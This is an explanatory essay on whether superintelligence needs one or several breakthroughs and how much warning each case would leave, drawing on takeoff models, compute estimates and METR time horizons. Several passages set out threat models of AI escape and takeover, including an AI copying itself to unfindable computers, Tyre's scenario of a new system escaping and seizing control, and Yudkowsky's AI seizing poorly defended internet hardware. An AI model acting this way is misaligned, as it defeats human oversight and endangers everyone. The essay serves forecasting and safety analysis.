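# Does superintelligence need one breakthrough or several, and how much warning would each leave?

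## What the question asks and the ideas needed to follow it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and people who expect it to be built disagree about whether getting there from today's AI will take only more computers and data, one decisive idea, a handful of distinct advances, or a long run of small ones. The answer affects how long people would have to react, once researchers had supplied whatever is missing, before they could no longer control such a system.

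In November 2026, Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco now centers on whether AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. In September, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that runaway self-improvement was not imminent.

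### The basic terms

How capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence is partly a matter of choice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. To qualify, a system would have to reliably beat them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it does nothing else.

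Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A single AGI could do the work of an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer, each about as well as the person it replaced. Sources define AGI differently too. Genewein and colleagues take the median person as their standard, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement,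 though. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Developers build today's leading models in stages. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of human-made text through the network and gradually adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. This later training has recently begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, as Genewein and colleagues note. Once released, the model can reason at length before it answers, look things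 up and run other programs, but its parameters no longer change.

That recipe as a whole is a paradigm, a basic way of building AI. An earlier paradigm was to write out by hand the rules a machine should follow. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the basic method the same, as when a developer trains the same kind of network again with ten times the computing power. A breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible something that more work on existing methods would not have achieved for years. The usual example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are built on.

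Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years, so reaching AGI in January and superintelligence in June would be a fast takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different ranges in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made many of these terms common: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. By his definitions, the takeoff from January to June would be moderate.

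Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. An engineer who notices a misbehaving system and shuts it down has kept control, but may well have lost it if the system has copied itself to computers that nobody can find and is still running there.

The warning period is the time between the first widely recognised sign that loss of control is near and the point after which nobody can prevent it. Suppose that in March investigators prove that an AI system tried to escape from its developer's computers, governments believe them, and from December onwards any attempt to control that system's successors would fail. The warning period would then be nine months, however long the takeoff lasted. It can also be zero. Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

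### Counting breakthroughs and measuring them

People often disagree about what counts as a breakthrough, so they can also disagree about how many are missing. Genewein and colleagues see a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm, as it stands, falls short of AGI. They say researchers are trying to add much longer working memory, sound decision-making in interactive settings, and continual learning, which means learning lastingly from new experience while in use instead of only in separate training runs. A reader could fairly count these as three missing breakthroughs, but Genewein and colleagues class such additions as "evolutions" of the current paradigm because large research communities are already working on them. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new network design or a new way of training.

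Specialists have not settled how many large advances produced AI's past progress. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct for language models to two changes, measuring on a logarithmic scale and relying partly on extrapolation. Given this disagreement, any exact count of the large advances still to come deserves some suspicion.

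It is less arbitrary to ask how big an advance is. One measure is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that developers add after a model's main training:

1. Train a model with an amount of computing power C and record its score on some test.
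2. Add the new technique to a model trained with the same C and record the better score.
3. Estimate C′, the computing power that a model without the technique would need to reach that better score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would need five times the computing power, the gain is 5. The same paper gives a real example, Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

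The last qualification matters because the number depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model on examples and ratings from people produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. Most of their figures are lower bounds drawn from other people's published results.

The other measure is the number of years of ordinary progress that an advance saves. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives an example in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), its survey of sudden jumps in the history of technology. A record that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and has now reached 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the advance came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

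This measure also has a weakness, because the result depends on which curve is used for the old trend. If ships had been growing exponentially, by a steady percentage each year, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. With a hyperbolic curve fitted to the same data, in which the percentage itself keeps rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

For language models, each measure can be converted into the other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7.2, which is nearly three halvings, or almost two years of progress in algorithms. But ordinary progress also depends on hardware and spending. Genewein and colleagues multiply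 yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), greater spending on hardware (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), and round the result down to about tenfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 7.2 equals only about ten months of progress.

The transformer's gain of 7.2 also depends on how much computing is used, so an idea that looks like a refinement on a small computer can look like a breakthrough on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, the network design that came before them, and found a gain of 7.9 in small experiments, about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 at those of 2023.

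### From Good's argument to Bostrom's relation

The worry about speed goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and argued it more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Gizmodo), provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Retellings often leave out that condition. In 1965, Good thought the missing piece was a better understanding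 of the human brain, human thought, or both.

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The argument implies that AI would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might be very slow.

Bostrom's book supplied a way to talk about the speed. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the relation as

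rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving.

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Effort includes the work of human researchers and, increasingly, of the AI itself. Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities, which Benthall (2017) complained about in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, so the relation is useful for thinking but not for forecasting. It can still make one point clear with invented numbers. Suppose human-level AI scores 100 on some scale and superintelligence scores 200.

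| What happens after human-level AI | Effort | Difficulty | Points gained per year | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| Effort rises twentyfold | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 6 months |
| Difficulty falls to a twentieth | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 6 months |
| Effort grows in step with the AI's level | 100 to 200 | 10 | 10 to 20 | about 7 years |
| Effort and difficulty both grow in step with it | 100 to 200 | 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 years |

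The second and third rows both end in a fast takeoff, but by different routes. Effort might jump without any new idea, because a company sets many copies of an AI system to work on AI research. Difficulty might collapse because, in Bostrom's example, researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. Such an insight would release a capability overhang, which is ability already present in computers, data or existing models that stays unused until one missing part arrives. Some overhangs run out. Developers now train models on much of the internet from the start, which leaves less room for the leap Bostrom suggested a new human-level AI might make by reading all of it.

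The last two rows follow Benthall's objection. When the AI's own work feeds back into its improvement and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the explosion that Good described. If difficulty rises along with intelligence, growth is only linear. The fourth row also gives those who expect an explosion a reason for caution, because exponential growth need not be quick. With these numbers, the feedback loop saves only three years out of ten. Bostrom thought that effort would rise during takeoff and difficulty would probably fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace set out the argument in ten steps but was not convinced. She thought the step most open to dispute was the claim that a high ratio of effort to difficulty would lead to explosive growth, or the claim that AI would soon do most of the work of improving itself.

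A fast takeoff need not break any trend, either. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate keeps rising, so change that looks abrupt to those living through it can still follow the curve exactly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this "continuous, but fast". Its model case is the growth of the world economy over ten thousand years, a scale on which the industrial revolution looks sudden but still fits the curve.

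### Four views of what is missing

Some people think that scaling the present paradigm, with routine engineering, will lead to superintelligence without another breakthrough. Others think that one decisive idea is missing and that the rest is mostly in place. A third group expects several distinct breakthroughs, each solving a problem the others leave open. A fourth doubts that breakthroughs are the right thing to count, because they expect progress to come from a long series of small improvements, none of which would look decisive at the time.

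## How the number of missing breakthroughs affects the warning period

The more breakthroughs are missing, the more time people seem to have, because researchers must find each one, the search takes years, and every success is a milestone that outsiders can see. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument. It lists six problems: hierarchical planning (splitting a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. The post argues that language models have made no progress on any of the six, so AGI is still as far off as the time it will take to solve them. A commenter on *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* argues similarly that people who expect a new paradigm to bring AGI suddenly should expect it late, since a new paradigm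 takes more than ten years to find and might take centuries.

More missing breakthroughs can lengthen the wait for superintelligence without lengthening the warning. The number of missing breakthroughs, the time between them, the new ability each one releases, and the speed at which developers exploit them can all vary independently. Suppose six breakthroughs are missing, each takes five years, and the sixth turns a useful assistant into an uncontrollable superintelligence within a month. The wait lasts thirty years, but if nobody is alarmed before the sixth breakthrough, the warning period lasts less than a month. Now suppose no breakthroughs are missing, AI improves steadily for four years until nobody could regain control of it, and an accident at the end of the first year convinces governments of the danger. They then have three years to act.

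### How long the wait might last

A small model can isolate the effect of the number. Its figures are invented, and it is an illustration, not a forecast. Assume that a breakthrough takes three years on average and that, as long as it has not arrived, the chance of its arriving next week is always the same. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. The chance that the breakthrough has arrived after t years is

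1 − e^(−t/3),

where e is about 2.718. Setting this equal to 5% gives t = −3 × ln(0.95), or 0.154 years. So a single missing breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving within about eight weeks.

Now suppose three breakthroughs are missing. If each builds on the one before, researchers must find them in sequence, and the three waits add up to nine years on average. The last breakthrough comes early only if all three waits are short, so the 5% point rises to about two and a half years. If different groups look for all three at once, the total wait is only as long as the slowest search. On average, the first success comes after one year, the second a year and a half later, and the last three years after that, for a total of 5.5 years.

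| What is missing | Average wait | Even chance by | 5% chance by | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 3 years | 2.1 years | 8 weeks | 28% |
| Three, sought in parallel | 5.5 years | 4.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.3% |
| Three, in sequence | 9 years | 8 years | 2.5 years | 0.5% |
| Three, after researchers have found two | 3 years | 2.1 years | 8 weeks | 28% |

These figures partly support the simple argument. Needing three breakthroughs in sequence instead of one triples the average wait. It also lengthens the 5% point, the time by which there is a 5% chance that the wait is over, by a factor of sixteen. Needing several breakthroughs therefore protects people from an early surprise even more than the average suggests. But once researchers have two of the three, the remaining wait is the same as for a single breakthrough, with a 5% chance of ending within eight weeks.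 When the searches run in parallel, this final wait takes up more than half of the average total.

The model also assumes that the average remaining wait for a breakthrough is still three years even after ten years without one. Real research may give more warning, because turning an idea into a working system takes time. If every breakthrough needs at least one year of development and then a random wait that averages two years, the overall average is still three years, but the time by which a single breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving increases from eight weeks to about thirteen months.

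The wait could also be shorter than the model predicts, because AI that speeds up research could shorten all the searches together, and two problems on a list may turn out to have one solution. For example, the six problems above include continual learning and learning from little data as separate items. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commenting on an essay by Dwarkesh Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), attributed much of AI's weakness at learning on the job to how little it learns from each example. If he is right, one idea might solve both problems.

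### Stored-up ability and the last gear

How much a breakthrough raises capabilities depends largely on the capability overhang that built up before it. While one part of a system is missing, developers keep improving the other parts, buying computers and gathering data, so even a modest idea that supplies the missing part can let years of progress take effect at once.

The later a breakthrough comes, the more computing power developers will have to apply to it. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues use for better hardware and higher spending, that power grows nearly fourfold a year, so developers would have about fifty times as much for a breakthrough that came three years later. Such growth cannot continue for long, and Patel expects it to end with this decade because chips, electricity and money are all limited.

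Greenblatt's comment contains a rough measure of the overhang. He estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected the largest training runs to reach 10^27 soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a developer found a way for AI to learn as much from each experience as a talented person does, using as much computing as a brain does, one system could get the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks the result would be vastly superhuman almost immediately, but he also thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns that efficiently. The overhang would be smaller if the new method needed much more computing for each lesson than a brain does.

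Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, described an extreme kind of overhang in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He imagined general intelligence as a machine that gains most of its power when somebody fits the last gear. A clock with one gear missing, for example, doesn't run at all, however well made the other gears are.

How much an AI's ability jumps when it gains its last missing component depends on how useful the other components are without it. Suppose ability depends on three components, each scored from 0 to 1, and two are perfect while the third is missing. If overall ability is the average of the scores, the AI is already at 0.67, and the last component adds only 0.33. If ability is the product of the scores, the same missing component keeps the AI at 0, and adding it raises ability to 1 in a single step.

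Yudkowsky's evidence came from evolution. By his figure, people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet their abilities differ enormously, so a few late changes to the brain may have had a very large effect. He called this only a light suggestion. The two lines separated long enough ago for many changes to add up, and evolution cannot build an animal that depends on a missing part, because every ancestor had to survive without it. He also said that none of this might apply to AI, which people design.

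Other technologies have arrived both gradually and suddenly. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, the first guns were worse than crossbows, and many separate inventions improved them over centuries. Powered flight came suddenly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few steps between gliding and powered flight. Nuclear weapons came suddenly despite a huge effort, because a chain reaction does not start until several advances come together. The essay argues that AI is too valuable for neglect to cause a jump, as it helped to do with aircraft. If so, a sudden leap in AI would need a cause more like the one behind nuclear weapons.

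Researchers disagree about whether there is such a cause. Suppose an AI understands language, accumulates knowledge and discovers new ways to act, but manages its own thinking badly. The essay's author suggests that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, would think it fairly capable, while Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would think it much less capable. In the arithmetic above, Christiano is closer to taking the average and MIRI to taking the product. The author leans towards Christiano's view on intuition, but does not know how seriously to take that intuition.

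There is at least some reason to think that a single last insight rarely completes a technology. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's version of this scenario conceivable, but thought that large projects seldom end that way and that his argument could be made about any unfinished technology.

### Tyre's argument: a longer wait and a sharper jump

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that companies would build something smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". He called this a wild guess and said that nobody knows how to calculate when it will happen (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

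Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, starts from that guess and argues that there is an enormous difference between zero missing breakthroughs and one. If none is missing, today's methods lead to superintelligence by themselves. Each new model would be somewhat better at long tasks, and models would progress from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, a senior developer and eventually a great researcher. Tyre calls this a soft takeoff, meaning a continuous one. It could still be fast, since the last stages might take only weeks or months inside one company, but there would be intermediate systems to examine along the way.

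If at least one breakthrough is missing, Tyre expects a hard takeoff, with a sudden jump. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers keep improving models that lack some essential ability, such as reorganising their concepts in the light of experience. These models already surpass people in breadth of knowledge, working memory and speed.
2. Someone has the missing idea and tries it in a system with all those strengths.
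3. The result is the first AI that can carry out the whole process of discovery. It may be as primitive by the standards of the new method as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, was among language models. But it starts out superhuman at everything its predecessors did well.
4. If its goals conflict with people's, it escapes, copies itself and takes control, perhaps within hours or days.

A longer wait can end in a sharper jump, and people who feel safe because an essential idea is missing may have the least warning when it is found. The unevenness Tyre describes is real. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, suggests that models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined and still be unable to learn continually. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* had similarly argued, in response to Bostrom's book, that a machine that already has a computer's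 other advantages will be superhuman overall as soon as the quality of its thinking reaches the human level.

Tyre's two cases also differ in how easily governments could intervene. Scaling is an expensive industrial process, and officials could find and regulate the data centres. A missing idea depends much more on one researcher's insight, which is hard to monitor, so governments that wanted to stop the last step might not know where to look.

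One of the argument's two weak points is the link between zero breakthroughs and a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* compares self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which a dying chain reaction can become self-sustaining just because somebody adds more uranium. In his example, an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra computing power sets off a runaway process without anyone having had a new idea. He notes that ancestral human brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

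The other weak point is the size of the missing breakthrough. The highest figure from Gundlach and colleagues for the transformer's gain is 352-fold, which equals only about two and a half years of ordinary progress at tenfold a year. An advance of that size would be startling, but it would produce superintelligence only if AI were already close or if the new ability were like the last gear a machine needs to run. Tyre's hard takeoff needs one of those conditions as well as a missing idea.

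### Weak first versions

A commenter in the same discussion replied to Tyre that new ideas first appear in weak versions and then improve step by step. The commenter's main example was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the preceding year and a half, yet progress had looked continuous. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1. Companies also test new ideas on small models first, which makes progress more gradual, although the gaps between the largest training runs can make it less so.

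The commenter still gave about a 10% chance to a jump, in which a breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level in roughly a month. The commenter gave another 40%, with less confidence, to a milder case in which very powerful AI appears while a method less than a year old is progressing unusually fast. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

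Even the transformer was less sudden than people tend to remember. Another participant in Tyre's discussion pointed out that earlier papers had introduced its central mechanism, self-attention, which lets a network weigh each word against the others. The 2017 transformer paper showed that a language model could rely on self-attention and drop an older mechanism called recurrence.

Patel combines the two positions in his view of continual learning. In June 2025 he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once developers solved it, because copies of a model could do every kind of job and pool what they learned. But he also expected a broken early version first, and plenty of notice. That December, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared it to learning from examples in a model's instructions, which GPT-3 had shown models could do well but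 which developers still had a lot to improve years later. He predicted that companies would release a weak form of continual learning in 2026, that rivals would soon copy the first to do so, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *When Memories Get Good* (2026) describes an even more gradual route, in which models get better at writing and using notes for themselves without a theoretical breakthrough.

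If these predictions are right, exploitation takes years and the overhang shrinks slowly. Still, a weak version warns only people who can see it and understand what it will become. The public could not try OpenAI's prototype for ten months. A weak start can also be followed by a jump, because companies spend little on a new method while it performs worse than the established one. Once it pulls ahead, they can move their money and computers to it, and it may improve much faster than its early record suggested. Tyre similarly expects that if a first version does something impressive that no earlier model could, its developers will want to scale it up. With the data centres already built, scaling it up might take no longer than a training run.

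The size of each step also affects whether people can use the time they have. One proposal for controlling advanced AI is to have weaker systems supervise slightly stronger ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that this could work even in a very fast takeoff if each system is only slightly more capable than its supervisors, but would probably fail if the difference were large. A new method can also make earlier preparations obsolete. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) warns that some technical safety research assumes a model's parameters stay fixed after training, which would be false for a model that keeps learning by changing its parameters during use.

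### Nobody knows the number

If three breakthroughs were missing, people could treat the second as an alarm, but only if they knew that just one was left. In the waiting-time model, the second would come three years before the last on average, and less than eight weeks before it in one case out of twenty.

In a later exchange, Tyre put the odds that AGI will come soon at roughly 40% through fairly ordinary research and 30% after a couple of big insights. He said the odds were similar because he could not tell the two situations apart, although he treats the difference between them as enormous in his argument.

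Not knowing how many breakthroughs are missing also makes an early surprise more likely than the best guess would suggest. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that three breakthroughs in sequence are missing and gives the other 10% to a single one. In the model, the last breakthrough then has about a 3.3% chance of arriving within a year, and about 87% of that chance comes from the single-breakthrough case.

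People have underestimated the number of missing breakthroughs before. Patel writes that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each looked like enough for AGI, but models acquired all three and AGI still had not arrived. By AGI he means automating something like 95% of knowledge work. He expects to say much the same in 2030 about continual learning. Observers who have seen several supposedly final obstacles fall without disaster may pay little attention when the last one falls. People can just as easily overestimate how much remains. If nine of a machine's ten parts are finished and there is no progress on the tenth, they may conclude that the machine is far away, when a single idea would complete it.

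A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* thought there might be years or decades of warning if runaway improvement could not begin until an AI could rewrite an AI textbook. There may well be that much time, but people would see only a series of useful products, each still missing some ability, and might not learn which missing ability was the last until a developer had supplied it.

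## The view that no further breakthrough is needed

People who think no further breakthrough is needed expect developers to reach superintelligence with present methods, more computing power, better training data and ordinary engineering. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, named four drivers of such progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. He predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) he reported that so far they had.

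In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be more capable than AGI requires, but still short of superintelligence. Several of the group's methods just extend a trend. One takes the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and continues it in a straight line. This gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even if AI speeds up research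 no more than it already does.

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a fallback for anyone who doubts that language models can get so far. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long the wait would be. Alexander's tool is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance that the next takes more than *t* further years is

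a ÷ (a + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is an even chance of an equally large advance within nine more years. The chance of going three more years without one is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one in that time. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander thinks the wait would be shorter than these estimates because the number of researchers keeps growing. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers to do that faster.

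The same arithmetic leaves a 75% chance that the wait is longer than three or five years. It also assumes that one advance is enough, and it uses no fact about AI except the age of an earlier discovery. It is a good reply to the claim that a missing paradigm puts AGI safely out of reach, but it can't show that a new paradigm is near or that none is needed. For that, people who hold this view rely on three kinds of measurement.

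### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computing needed for a result counts the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that ten is at the low end of published estimates. Some measurements put the gain from algorithms at six times a year instead of three, which would raise the overall growth to about twentyfold if the other factors stayed the same.

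| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 11.25 times | about 1,400 times |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | about 11,400 times |
| Spending stops rising | 4.5 times | about 90 times |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75 times | about 50 times |

Even with flat spending, developers would have about ninety times as much effective compute after three years. The last row fits the view less well, because extending a threefold yearly gain from algorithms assumes that new ideas will keep coming. That assumption is fairly safe if the gains come from many small refinements, as Genewein and colleagues believe. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the reconstructed gains to just two changes. If they are right, the forecast may depend on further breakthroughs, even though the forecasters say none are needed.

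Effective compute is also only an input, and nobody knows how much ability a given increase in it produces. Genewein and colleagues consider two extremes. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces steady, unspectacular progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, ability also grows tenfold a year. They think the true relationship could lie anywhere between these extremes.

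### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures ability more directly. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system has an even chance of completing, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
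2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The curve also shows what a stricter standard costs. If k is 1, a system with a 20-hour horizon at 50% reliability has only a 5-hour horizon at 80%.

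Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that the tenfold pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

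The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

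Multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not add a fixed amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

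METR's tasks are mostly about software, come with complete instructions and have answers a computer can score, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can take over any job for 27 hours. The human times come from newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, and someone who knew the work would often be quicker. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels. The AI agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work and not just on whether it passed automatic tests.

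### Tests that models outgrow

The third measurement is how quickly models saturate hard benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. METR added longer tasks to its collection in early 2026, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertain estimates become near such a ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

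Saturation is good evidence that models have mastered problems that testers recently thought very hard, but weaker evidence of how much they have improved. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A slightly higher score might reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. Most of these tests, like METR's main tasks, also consist of problems whose answers somebody can check.

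### Limits that gave way

People who expect present methods to be enough often point to obstacles that seemed to require a new idea but were overcome by extending existing methods. Hierarchical planning is an example. The Effective Altruism Forum post listed it among six problems on which there had been no progress, yet it's hard to imagine a model completing METR's longer tasks without such planning. A typical multi-hour task is to debug a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and METR doesn't count a set of short, independent problems as one long task. In under two years, models went from about an hour of such work to about a day while still using the transformer.

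Whether the progress in planning was refinement depends on what one counts as a breakthrough. Training models to reason at length produced much of that progress, and Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries in Astral Codex Ten includes it, dated 2024. A critic can fairly say that planning did need a breakthrough and that this training was it.

The other case concerns data, the subject of one of the main objections to this view. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted the end of pretraining in its familiar form because "we have but one internet", and developers had already used most of its text. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives an example that seemed to support this prediction. OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run of a model code-named Orion. Orion matched the older GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, but the rest brought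 diminishing returns, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. Sutskever's new company bet on a different kind of design.

Progress in pretraining then sped up. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 models predict a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Genewein and colleagues suggest getting around a shortage of text by training models on data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

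The new figures are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains, at least for code. They don't show why the gains resumed. If the cause was larger models or better data, that would support the view that no breakthrough is needed, but an unpublished new method could produce the same curve, and that would support the opposing view.

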